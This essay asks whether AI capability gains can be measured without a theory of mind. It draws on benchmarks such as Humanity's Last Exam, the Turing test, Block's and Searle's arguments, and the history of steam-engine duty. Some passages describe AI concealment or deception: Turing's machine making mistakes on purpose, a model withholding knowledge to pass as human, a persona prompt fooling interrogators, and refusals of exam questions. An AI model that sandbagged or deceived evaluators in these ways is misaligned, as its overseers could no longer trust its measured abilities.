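# Can AI Capability Gains Be Measured Without a Theory of Mind or Intelligence?

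## What it means to recognise an AI capability gain

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by testing AI systems, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best scores on most benchmarks rise from year to year. But scientists and philosophers have no settled theory of what minds, consciousness or general intelligence are, so it is unclear how much researchers can conclude from a rising score. It is also unclear whether, without such a theory, anyone can show by ordinary scientific standards that a machine has become more capable.

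Scores have risen especially fast on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Each question has a short, checkable answer. One is about category theory, and another is about how many tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark with nearly 1,000 contributing experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported that the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's model o1. In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model scored 74.2% "with tools".

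### What changed between the two scores

The words "with tools" matter because Phan and colleagues tested models that could neither search the web nor run code. Scores for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, give some idea of the difference tools make. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and a few other aids. The testers blocked web pages known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that the model had looked it up on such a page.

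It is also unclear which system produced the 74.2%. Anthropic ran the test with its safeguards on, which pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to other, less capable models. When the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated the earlier Claude Fable 5, another model took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions from tests that included Humanity's Last Exam. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a model inside such a product to a fragile glass in a protective box. A tester has to decide whether to measure the model alone or the whole product.

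The organisers tested each question on a panel of leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Because o1 was on that panel, its 8% score is mostly on questions it had already got wrong once, and Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. The filter probably did not distort the result much, though, since Grok 2, which was not on the panel, scored only 3.0%.

The exam also changed, from 3,000 questions in an early abstract of *Humanity's Last Exam* on Scale AI's website to 2,500 in the final set. The organisers have published the questions, so the developers of later models can read them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, therefore lists those models separately.

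Only one of these differences, the published questions, could in principle explain a large part of the rise, and the organisers keep a private set of questions to check for that. Tools cannot explain it, since Mythos Preview without tools scored seven times as high as o1. Something very probably improved a great deal in under two years, but it is harder to say what.

### Four claims that one score can support

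People who cite the 74.2% as progress may be making any of four claims, and these differ a lot in how far they go beyond the evidence:

1. Fable 5.2, with tools, answered 74.2% of these questions.
2. It can do about as well again, reliably, under the same stated conditions.
3. It is better at reasoning than the model before it.
4. It is more intelligent, and will do better on tasks that nobody has tried yet.

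The 74.2% score by itself describes performance, meaning what a system did on a given test. A chess player's performance, for example, is how they played in a particular game. Checking such a claim requires little more than an answer key and an honest record of the set-up.

A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions. A chess player's capability, for example, is how well they play, week after week, against opponents of a given strength. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a model's capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks. Under that definition, a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because an ambiguous question or a garbled answer might explain it.

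Statistics closes part of the gap between performance and capability. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,500 questions, the margin is ±1.1 percentage points for o1's 8.0%, as in the *Nature* version, and about ±1.7 points for a score of 74.2%. But the formula accounts only for chance in the selection of questions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that AI models' scores also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context, and a benchmark usually words each question only one way. What counts as a capability therefore depends in part on how people choose to measure it, as Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*.

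A system's willingness to answer a question is separate from its ability to answer it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A refusal is evidence about a propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system tends to do, but it doesn't show whether the system could have answered.

The scores support the word "better" in the claim that Fable 5.2 is better at reasoning than its predecessor. Anthropic reports 65.6% for Fable 5.1, also with tools, with safeguards on and at the highest effort setting. The gap is 8.6 points, and chance in the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.5 points. Scale Labs, which runs a public leaderboard for the exam, likewise groups models by statistical significance rather than raw score.

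"Reasoning" is the weak part. Reasoning ability is a construct, an attribute that people infer from test results because they cannot observe it directly. Anthropic lists the exam under "Multidisciplinary reasoning", but the hummingbird question looks mostly like a test of knowledge, and a model with web access could gain points on such questions just by searching better.

Whether the label is fair is a question of validity, the degree to which the evidence supports a given reading of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which includes common sense and adaptability. The same score can therefore be valid for one claim and not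 for another. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Statisticians often represent a construct as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that they estimate from observed scores. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from many benchmarks to estimate where AI models fall on a single capability scale.

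The strongest claim is about intelligence and untried tasks, and Phan and colleagues decline to make it. They write that high accuracy on their exam would not alone suggest that a model can do research autonomously or has "artificial general intelligence". A person who could answer three quarters of the questions would very likely be good at many other things, because certain abilities tend to go together in people. But *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that tests designed for humans often transfer poorly to non-human agents. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats a high benchmark score as a sign of broader ability only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts behind the questions. Outsiders can rarely check what a model trained on.

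Someone who uses the exam to predict how useful a model will be to a working chemist is using a surrogate measure, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome they care about. Surrogates can fail badly. Jo and Wilson mention that accuracy is a misleading measure for software that detects a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in a thousand, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 99.9% of the time but never finds a case.

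### Four meanings of "theory"

Some people who say that measurement needs a theory mean an account of what counts as success at a task and what makes one item harder than another. For addition problems, difficulty might depend on the number of digits. Voudouris and colleagues want testers to settle on such features before the test and then vary them, much as an engineer raises the force on a glass until it breaks. Testers reason in a circle if they call a task hard only because systems fail at it and then explain the failures by saying that the task is hard.

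Others mean an account of the measuring instrument, including why scores should rise with ability and what else can change them, such as leaked questions, the wording of prompts or mistakes in the answer key. Mistakes in the key are a current concern for Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree over 15.4% of its public questions, so a scientist who answered every question correctly might well score less than 100%.

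Voudouris and colleagues hold that measurement does not depend on an account of the mechanism, meaning the parts and processes inside the system that produce its answers. A tester can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail at mathematics without knowing why it fails there.

Finally there are theories of mind or of intelligence in general, which would explain what minds are and how they work. (Psychologists also use "theory of mind" for a person's ability to attribute beliefs to others, which is a different subject.)

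Whether recognising a gain takes a theory depends on both the claim and the kind of theory:

| Claim | Account of the task | Account of the instrument | Account of the mechanism | Theory of mind or intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It answered 74.2% of these questions | Only an answer key | Only enough to trust the marking | No | No |
| It does so reliably under stated conditions | Yes: which tasks and conditions count as the same | Yes: sampling error, wording, leaks | No | No |
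| It is better at reasoning than its predecessor | Yes: which questions call for reasoning | Yes: why better reasoning raises the score, and what else does | In dispute | A definition of reasoning, but no general theory |
| It is more intelligent and will do better on untried tasks | Yes: how untried tasks resemble tried ones | Yes: how far the scale extends | In dispute | For "more intelligent", yes; for the forecast, in dispute |

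Most of the argument is about the lower right of this table. Suppose two models each gain eight points, one because it derives more of the answers and the other because it searches better. Examining the mechanism might reveal which is which, but so might removing the search tool, or changing the numbers in the questions and rerunning the test. Experiments like these can reveal a lot without examining a model's internals, but people disagree about whether they are enough.

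The claim in the bottom row combines two claims. "More intelligent" has no clear meaning without at least a rough account of what intelligence is. "Will do better on untried tasks" is a forecast, which anyone can check by trying the tasks. But people want the forecast beforehand, and some tasks should never be tried, such as designing a viable virus, an example given by Voudouris and colleagues. In such cases the forecaster has to extrapolate from other tasks. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), this requires going beyond scores on particular tasks to estimate latent variables such as capabilities. Estimating them requires a theory of capability, an explicit model of how ability at a task produces scores, but the model need not include any view of what a mind is.

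### The main positions

Disagreements about AI scores are often about how much theory to require. Most views fit one of five positions, and a person can consistently take one position on a modest claim and another on an ambitious one.

- Outcomes suffice: if olympiad scores reliably predict results in college linear algebra, they are valid for that use even if nobody can define "mathematical reasoning", a view that Salaudeen and colleagues take from the psychology of testing.
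- Measurement and theory grow together: Voudouris and colleagues think that testers can start from partial or even wrong ideas about what makes tasks hard and correct them as results come in, as the makers of early thermometers did with heat.
- Controlled comparison suffices: if testers change one thing, hold everything else fixed and see a difference that chance would rarely produce, they have established an effect, whatever lies behind it.
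- A theory of the construct is needed: Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what being capable at the task means, and should state it.
- A mechanism is needed: until researchers know which processes inside a system produce its answers, they cannot tell a real gain in ability from a better shortcut.

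## Turing's imitation game: is behaviour enough?

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), makes the best-known case for judging a machine by its outputs alone. Turing started from the question "Can machines think?" and declined to define "think". He wrote that if the word's meaning lies in its common use, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he called absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one that an experiment could answer.

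### From "can machines think?" to a game

Turing began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and "machine" means a digital computer. With the right program and enough memory and speed, any digital computer can imitate any other. The question therefore becomes whether some program would make a computer play the game well.

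Typing keeps looks and voices out of the game, and it lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. (The answer he gives to the sum is out by 100. Elsewhere he says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.)

The imitation game doesn't require anyone to know how the machine works. Turing wanted to allow for engineers who build a machine that works but can't satisfactorily describe how, because their methods are largely experimental. Companies make language models in much the same way today. Turing also accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs so much from human thought that it loses the game, so losing is weak evidence that a machine can't think.

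Turing expected an objection about consciousness, which he quoted from a 1949 lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson said that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt, and know that it has written it. Turing replied that, on the extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, but with them we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

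He added that examiners already use something like his game. In an oral exam, they ask follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has just learnt the answers by heart. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty. It is weaker against someone who says that other people are made of the same stuff as we are, which gives us a reason besides their behaviour to think they have minds.

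### What happened when people ran the test

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with that time limit. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a recruitment site for study participants. In each game an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system, then said which one was the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, each system would be picked as the person in about half its games.

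| System | Undergraduates chose it as the human | Prolific participants chose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The "persona" was a page of instructions to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. When GPT-4.5 was given these instructions, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person in nearly three quarters of games.

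ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for key words and fills in stock replies. If someone mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the interrogators weren't just guessing, and its low score over 133 games suggests they weren't.

The margin by which a system passes depends a lot on the threshold. GPT-4.5 passed overall by Turing's 70% figure, even with the minimal prompt, since interrogators picked correctly only 64% of the time. ELIZA missed that threshold by less than three points among the Prolific participants.

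The bottom two rows are a bigger problem for using the game to measure capability. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, yet the two had nearly the same score. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that it lacked knowledge any AI should have. A model that can answer more questions may therefore do worse unless it withholds some answers.

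Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system seems and does not directly test intelligence. Real people don't always seem humanlike either. In an earlier version, in which each interrogator talked to only one witness, interrogators judged real people to be human only 66% of the time (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*). *Beyond the Turing test*, from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge, describes a recent article in *Science* that proposes dropping the comparison with humans altogether and asking whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.

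The 2025 result still supports the narrow capability claim that GPT-4.5, with the right prompt, can reliably pass for a person in a five-minute chat with a member of the public.

### Block's table of replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no conversation, however good, could prove that a machine is intelligent. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

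Block first made Turing's idea as strong as he could. Programs like ELIZA fool some human judges, and other judges might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. So his version drops the judges and defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block then described a machine with that capacity. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Suppose that a huge team writes down every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It always replies sensibly, but Block says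 it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of anything clever it says, such as a good pun.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. It doesn't require a machine to work like a brain, and he would call Martians intelligent even if they thought in a completely different way. He admits that he can't say exactly what kind of processing intelligence needs. But he says we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive, even if we had no better definition. So Block needs to know something about the mechanism to judge whether behaviour is intelligent, but he doesn't need a full theory of intelligence.

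One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has about 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

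Defenders of Turing could add to the definition that the machine must not rely on such an explosion of stored cases. Block replies that this would be a condition on what happens inside the machine, and he was arguing that the definition needs such a condition.

Block seems to be right about the definition, but people who test AI systems usually aren't defining intelligence. The systems they test have limited memory, so one that gives sensible answers to thousands of new questions can't be looking them all up. Smaller amounts of memorisation are still a worry. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls the possibility that a machine has memorised its answers the best argument against such tests.

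Block does not dispute the first two of the four claims that a benchmark score might support, since his machine performs well and does so reliably. He denies that it is intelligent, and he would also deny that it is good at reasoning if "reasoning" means a way of reaching answers. The machine also shows how forecasts based on a score can fail, because it would run out of replies after an hour.

### Searle's Chinese room

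In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) went further than Block and argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions about those stories. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

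One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain a second system, which does understand it. Searle objects that their only reason for believing this is that the system gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. It's hard to see how either side could persuade the other with this example, since each relies on an intuition the other doesn't share.

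Searle accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind. If a robot acted like a person in a wide range of situations, he says, it would be rational to assume that it had a mind until we found out that a program was producing the behaviour.

Searle also accepts that the answers in his story are as good as a native speaker's. His argument applies equally to every program. He says that a computer's understanding is zero, so the argument can't show whether one model is better than another. The room in his story would still get higher marks with a better rule book. Searle's argument bears on the claim that a model is "more intelligent", and on the claim that it is "better at reasoning" if reasoning requires understanding. Block's argument is more useful to a tester, because it distinguishes between programs that work in different ways.

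### Succeeding if it tried

If a machine can be capable without being intelligent, it would help to define capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a 2024 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried.

The tester first decides which questions make up the task and what counts as success. The model then has the capability if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt and settings, its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. This fits the view of capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass.

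Harding and Sharadin replace the word "trying" with two checks that don't assume the model has a mind. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but stay the same if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that passes both checks counts as trying to add, even if it gets the sums wrong. If the prompt had told the model to say 57 whatever the question, 57 would still be the right answer to 23 + 34, but the model would give the same answer to 24 + 34. The tester would discard that answer, and would be wary of the whole result if only a few answers were left.

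In the Turing test, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the minimal prompt and 73% with the persona prompt. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds under one set of conditions, so GPT-4.5 could pass for a person before anyone had written the persona prompt. The 36% measures its performance with a poor prompt.

The persona prompt doesn't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, because the model still had to reply to whatever the interrogator said. Harding and Sharadin rule out prompts that give away the answers, but this one supplied a style and some background facts. The minimal prompt already told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, so the persona did more than get it to try. It probably made the attempts more successful, much as asking a model to write out its reasoning helps it do sums.

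Under this definition, a model whose score doubles with a better prompt hasn't gained a capability, because it had the capability all along. To show that a new model has gained one, a tester has to show that the old model couldn't do the task with any suitable prompt, and perhaps nobody has found the right one yet. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend comparing each model under its own best conditions. That seems fairer than giving every model the same prompt, but the result then depends on how hard people have searched for good prompts.

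Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often and leaves the capability in place. They acknowledge a difficult case, in which training has changed a model so thoroughly that it would never try. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried.

Block's machine would probably pass both checks for conversation, since it has a sensible reply to everything. Harding and Sharadin can accept that, because they say a man who has memorised every Ming vase can detect forgeries. But memorising a few is not enough, and they cite a study in which GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. Its score on those questions is weak evidence of whether it can work out causes in new cases. They concede that their checks can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs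 under all conditions, and that testers may then have to look inside the model.

### The charge of behaviourism

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) made a much stronger claim than Harding and Sharadin's. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, they answered that it does. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.) They start from an informal definition of general intelligence: a system has it if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can (quoted in a reader's comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, 2026).

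Their evidence, in the passages reproduced in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, includes GPT-4.5's 73%, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. According to *If AGI Is Already Here, Then This Is an Emergency of Care* (2026), they argue that we should infer intelligence in machines as we do in one another, by looking for the best explanation of behaviour.

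The 73% figure is the weakest evidence on the list, for the reasons Jones and Bergen themselves give. The mathematical results and the confirmed hypotheses are much better evidence because sounding human is not enough to produce them.

The reader on Leiter Reports objects that the definition fails because a large enough look-up table could also do all those tasks. This is Block's argument, and it succeeds against the definition. It is much weaker against an inference to the best explanation, because a table of that size is not a serious explanation of what any real system does.

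Other critics say that the whole approach is a return to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* makes a similar complaint about functionalism, to which it traces the claim that AI already has general intelligence. It describes functionalism as assuming that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That assumption is better called behaviourism, because functionalists, as Block describes them, define mental states by their causal roles and so also consider what happens between input and output.

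The charge is fair against someone who says that passing the tests is all there is to intelligence, but much less fair as a criticism of testing. A doctor can diagnose an illness from its symptoms without thinking that the illness is only those symptoms. Testers can also check for simpler explanations of a good score. Harding and Sharadin do this by changing the numbers in a sum, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell urges the field to use controls. But a tester who skips such checks and infers intelligence from the score alone is treating behaviour as sufficient evidence.

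*Turing cycles* (2026) instead objects mainly to the question itself, though it also criticises some details of the *Nature* argument, including a slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The main objection has considerable merit for tracking AI progress. Whether current systems are "human-level" depends heavily on where one draws the line, but people can often agree that one model does more than another without drawing it.

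### Why most writers leave consciousness out

*If AGI Is Already Here, Then This Is an Emergency of Care* says that the *Nature* article doesn't claim AI systems are conscious and that it separates intelligence from having goals of one's own. Most people who write about AI capabilities do something similar. Closer To Truth's *Turing's Imitation Machine Thought and the Hidden Mind* points out that Turing never argued that a machine could be conscious, and it treats machine consciousness as a further claim.

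The main reason for the separation is practical. A tester can check whether a model solves a problem, and would give it the same mark whether or not it felt anything while solving it. There is no agreed test for that feeling, and researchers shouldn't have to wait for one before they can say that a new model is better at chess than an old one.

Jefferson disagreed, at least about what it would take for a machine to equal a brain. Searle's disagreement concerns intentionality, the property of thoughts that makes them about something. He holds that a system has intentionality only if it has causal powers equal to those of a brain. On his view, it is wrong to say that a computer literally "understands" a story, however well it answers questions about it. But he doesn't object to using computers as tools, and he could agree that one tool works better than another.

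A machine's performance can't be judged separately from its feelings when a feeling is part of the task. Turing's list of things people said a machine would never do includes enjoying strawberries and cream. An examiner can mark a machine's sonnet without knowing whether it felt anything, but would need to know that to judge whether it enjoyed the strawberries.

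## Steam engines: performance measured before thermodynamics

Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century before anyone could correctly explain how heat does work. Thomas Newcomen built the first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines, and James Watt's more efficient design was in use by 1776. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* in 1824. According to the historian C. W. Smith, thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, took shape only around 1850, when the physicist Rudolf Clausius responded to a paper on Carnot by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin.

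By then the best engines did nearly twenty times as much work per bushel of coal as a typical engine of the 1760s. Engineers knew this from measurement, and their record is probably the best historical evidence for the view that people can recognise a gain from results alone.

### Water raised per bushel of coal

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall flooded easily, and their owners had to bring in coal by sea from Wales, so they wanted to know how much water an engine could pump for the coal it burned. This figure, which Watt called the engine's duty, was the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) quotes the historian Donald Cardwell, who compares duty to a car's miles per gallon.

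The calculation was simple:

duty = (weight of water per stroke × length of stroke × number of strokes) ÷ bushels of coal

Suppose an engine lifts 60,000 pounds of water 8 feet with each stroke, makes 200,000 strokes in a month and burns 1,600 bushels of coal. Its duty is 60 million foot-pounds per bushel.

The engineer John Smeaton had used a similar measure slightly earlier. In 1769 he surveyed the Newcomen engines around Newcastle and found an average duty of 5.59 million. He then set up an experimental engine at his house and changed one part at a time until he found the best proportions. An engine he built in 1772 had a duty of 9.45 million.

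A good deal of money depended on such figures. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal that their engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine. The engineer William Pole reported in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) that they used a Newcomen duty of about 7 million as the baseline. That figure left out Smeaton's improvements, which had added 40 or 50 per cent to the duty, and the omission later drew complaints.

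The choice of baseline engine made a big difference to the bill. To do a billion foot-pounds of work, an engine with a duty of 20 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal needs 50 bushels and one with a duty of 7 million needs about 143, so the owner would pay for a saving of 93 bushels. Compared with an engine of Smeaton's type, with a duty of about 10 million, the saving would be only 50 bushels. Researchers who report an AI system's gain over a weak baseline invite the same complaint, that the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

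### Lean's Engine Reporter

When Watt's patent expired in 1800, the mine owners stopped paying Boulton and Watt and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish the engines' figures every month. They hired Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to collect them, and the publication became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* and ran until 1904. According to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001), the managers wanted to spread the best methods quickly and to make the engineers compete. Each entry gave the engine's duty, its dimensions, its coal consumption and the name of the engineer in charge.

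The table combines figures from Nuvolari and Pole.

| Year | Engines | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Average of 15 Newcomen engines around Newcastle | 5.6 |
| 1772 | Newcomen engine improved by Smeaton | 9.5 |
| 1793 | Average of 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 |
| 1821 | Average in the *Reporter* | 28 |
| 1821 | Best in the *Reporter* | 47 |
| 1844 | Average in the *Reporter* | Over 50 |
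| 1844 | Best in the *Reporter* | Over 100 |

Most of the rise after 1811 came from using steam at higher pressure and cutting off the supply early in each stroke, so that the steam in the cylinder pushed the piston the rest of the way as it expanded. Engineers had no sound theory of why this saved so much coal. Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that the published figures partly made up for the missing theory, because engineers could see which designs did well, copy them and try small changes.

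Cornish engineers could also settle arguments by trial. In 1825 two engines of similar size, one with a single cylinder and the other with two, ran at the same mine. Both had a duty of about 42 million, and the engineers dropped the two-cylinder design because it cost more to build and maintain.

The *Reporter*'s contribution to the rise is harder to determine. Copper mining was booming, so engineers had many new engines to experiment with. Some early gains also came from old engines. A Boulton and Watt engine at Stray Park went from 16 million to 32 million within about three years of its first report. If better stoking and maintenance explain the increase, the engine had been capable of the higher figure all along, like an AI model whose score doubles with a better prompt.

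### Why duty needed no theory of heat

Everyone involved already understood pounds, feet and bushels. They did not need to know what heat was to weigh water, count strokes, or agree that an engine that pumped the same amount of water with half the coal was better for the mine.

The measure also stayed close to what the buyers wanted, because they needed water out of the mine and paid for coal, which merchants in Cornwall sold by the bushel until the end of 1836. If the duty figures had been wrong, the owners would have found out from their coal bills. John Taylor, one of the leading mine owners, answered sceptics by writing that "the unerring testimony of the account books of mines" confirmed the improvement.

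The managers of a London waterworks doubted the Cornish figures, so when they installed a Cornish engine in 1838, they required the supplier to pay a penalty if the engine didn't keep up a duty of 90 million for twelve months. They didn't have to decide whether anyone's explanation of the engine was right.

Steam engines make a very strong case for judging by outcomes, but that case relies on the output being valuable in itself. A mine owner wants water pumped, whereas hardly anyone needs the answers to the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. People care about that exam because they think the score indicates something else, and measuring output against cost, as a mine owner can with a coal bill, can't confirm that it does.

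Measuring duty required some theory, though not a theory of heat. It assumed that lifting 100 pounds by one foot counts as the same amount of work as lifting one pound by 100 feet. It also required understanding the instruments, including what the stroke counter recorded and how much water the pumps actually held.

### Disputes about the figures

Many engineers outside Cornwall didn't believe the *Reporter*. In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended the engines of the Lancashire cotton district, called the figures "gross exaggerations" and put the real duty at about 30 million.

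The measurements were flawed. Lean and his successors calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps, although the pumps sometimes leaked or drew in air. When engineers measured the water directly at three engines, they found 4, 7.6 and 13.5 per cent less water than the reports implied. Pole and another engineer, Thomas Wicksteed, concluded that the *Reporter* usually overstated the water by 4 to 10 per cent.

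Bushels caused confusion too, because a bushel is a measure of volume. Early commentators assumed that a bushel of coal weighed 84 pounds, as it did with Newcastle coal. But when Thomas Lean weighed bushels at 31 Cornish mines in 1831, the average was over 92 pounds, and from 1835 the reports used 94. Comparing a Cornish engine with a Newcastle one bushel for bushel therefore allowed the Cornish engine about 12 per cent more coal by weight.

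Engineers could also cheat, most easily by setting the engine to make shorter strokes than the ones in the formula. They couldn't easily tamper with the number of strokes, because the reporter fitted each engine with a locked counter and kept the key. When a result was outstanding or doubtful, several independent observers watched the engine for a day or two.

The *Reporter* also didn't cover every engine, since owners chose whether to take part and paid a fee. Nuvolari calculates from surveys of working engines that it covered 52 per cent of them in 1834, 40 per cent in 1838 and only 13 per cent in 1864. Large engines were over-represented. In 1838 it included all four of the largest, but only a quarter of those with cylinders 20 to 30 inches across. Large engines also tended to be more efficient, so the published average was probably higher than the true average for the county.

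None of this comes close to explaining the whole rise. Errors of around 10 per cent can't turn 47 million into 100 million, and an error that stays the same from year to year has no effect on the trend. But a small difference between two engines may well have been due to error alone.

### Where a high duty misled

A high duty did not make an engine good at jobs other than pumping. Cornish engines moved in jerks because the steam pushed hard at the start of each stroke and then weakened. This was fine for a pump, but spinning cotton needs steady motion. Engineers could smooth the motion by expanding the steam through two cylinders, but they lost some of the fuel saving. Nuvolari's figures imply a duty of about 37 million for a good mill engine of this kind in 1841, when the average Cornish pumping engine exceeded 50 million.

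Coal was also much cheaper in Lancashire than in Cornwall, so saving it was worth less. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) notes that the new engine spread slowly, even though its fuel efficiency immediately attracted wide discussion. Some of the delay was reasonable, but Nuvolari thinks the mill owners had little excuse by the early 1840s.

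Even in the mines, duty left out the cost of repairs. By the early 1840s engineers were using steam at about 50 pounds per square inch, which hit the piston so hard that parts wore out and broke more often. An engine's duty could therefore improve while its owner spent more on repairs.

### What thermodynamics added

Duty could rank engines, but it did not show how much they could improve. Around 1798, Watt inspected an engine at Herland, in Cornwall, with a duty of 27 million. He called it perfect and said nobody should expect further improvement. Within forty years, the best engines had three times that duty.

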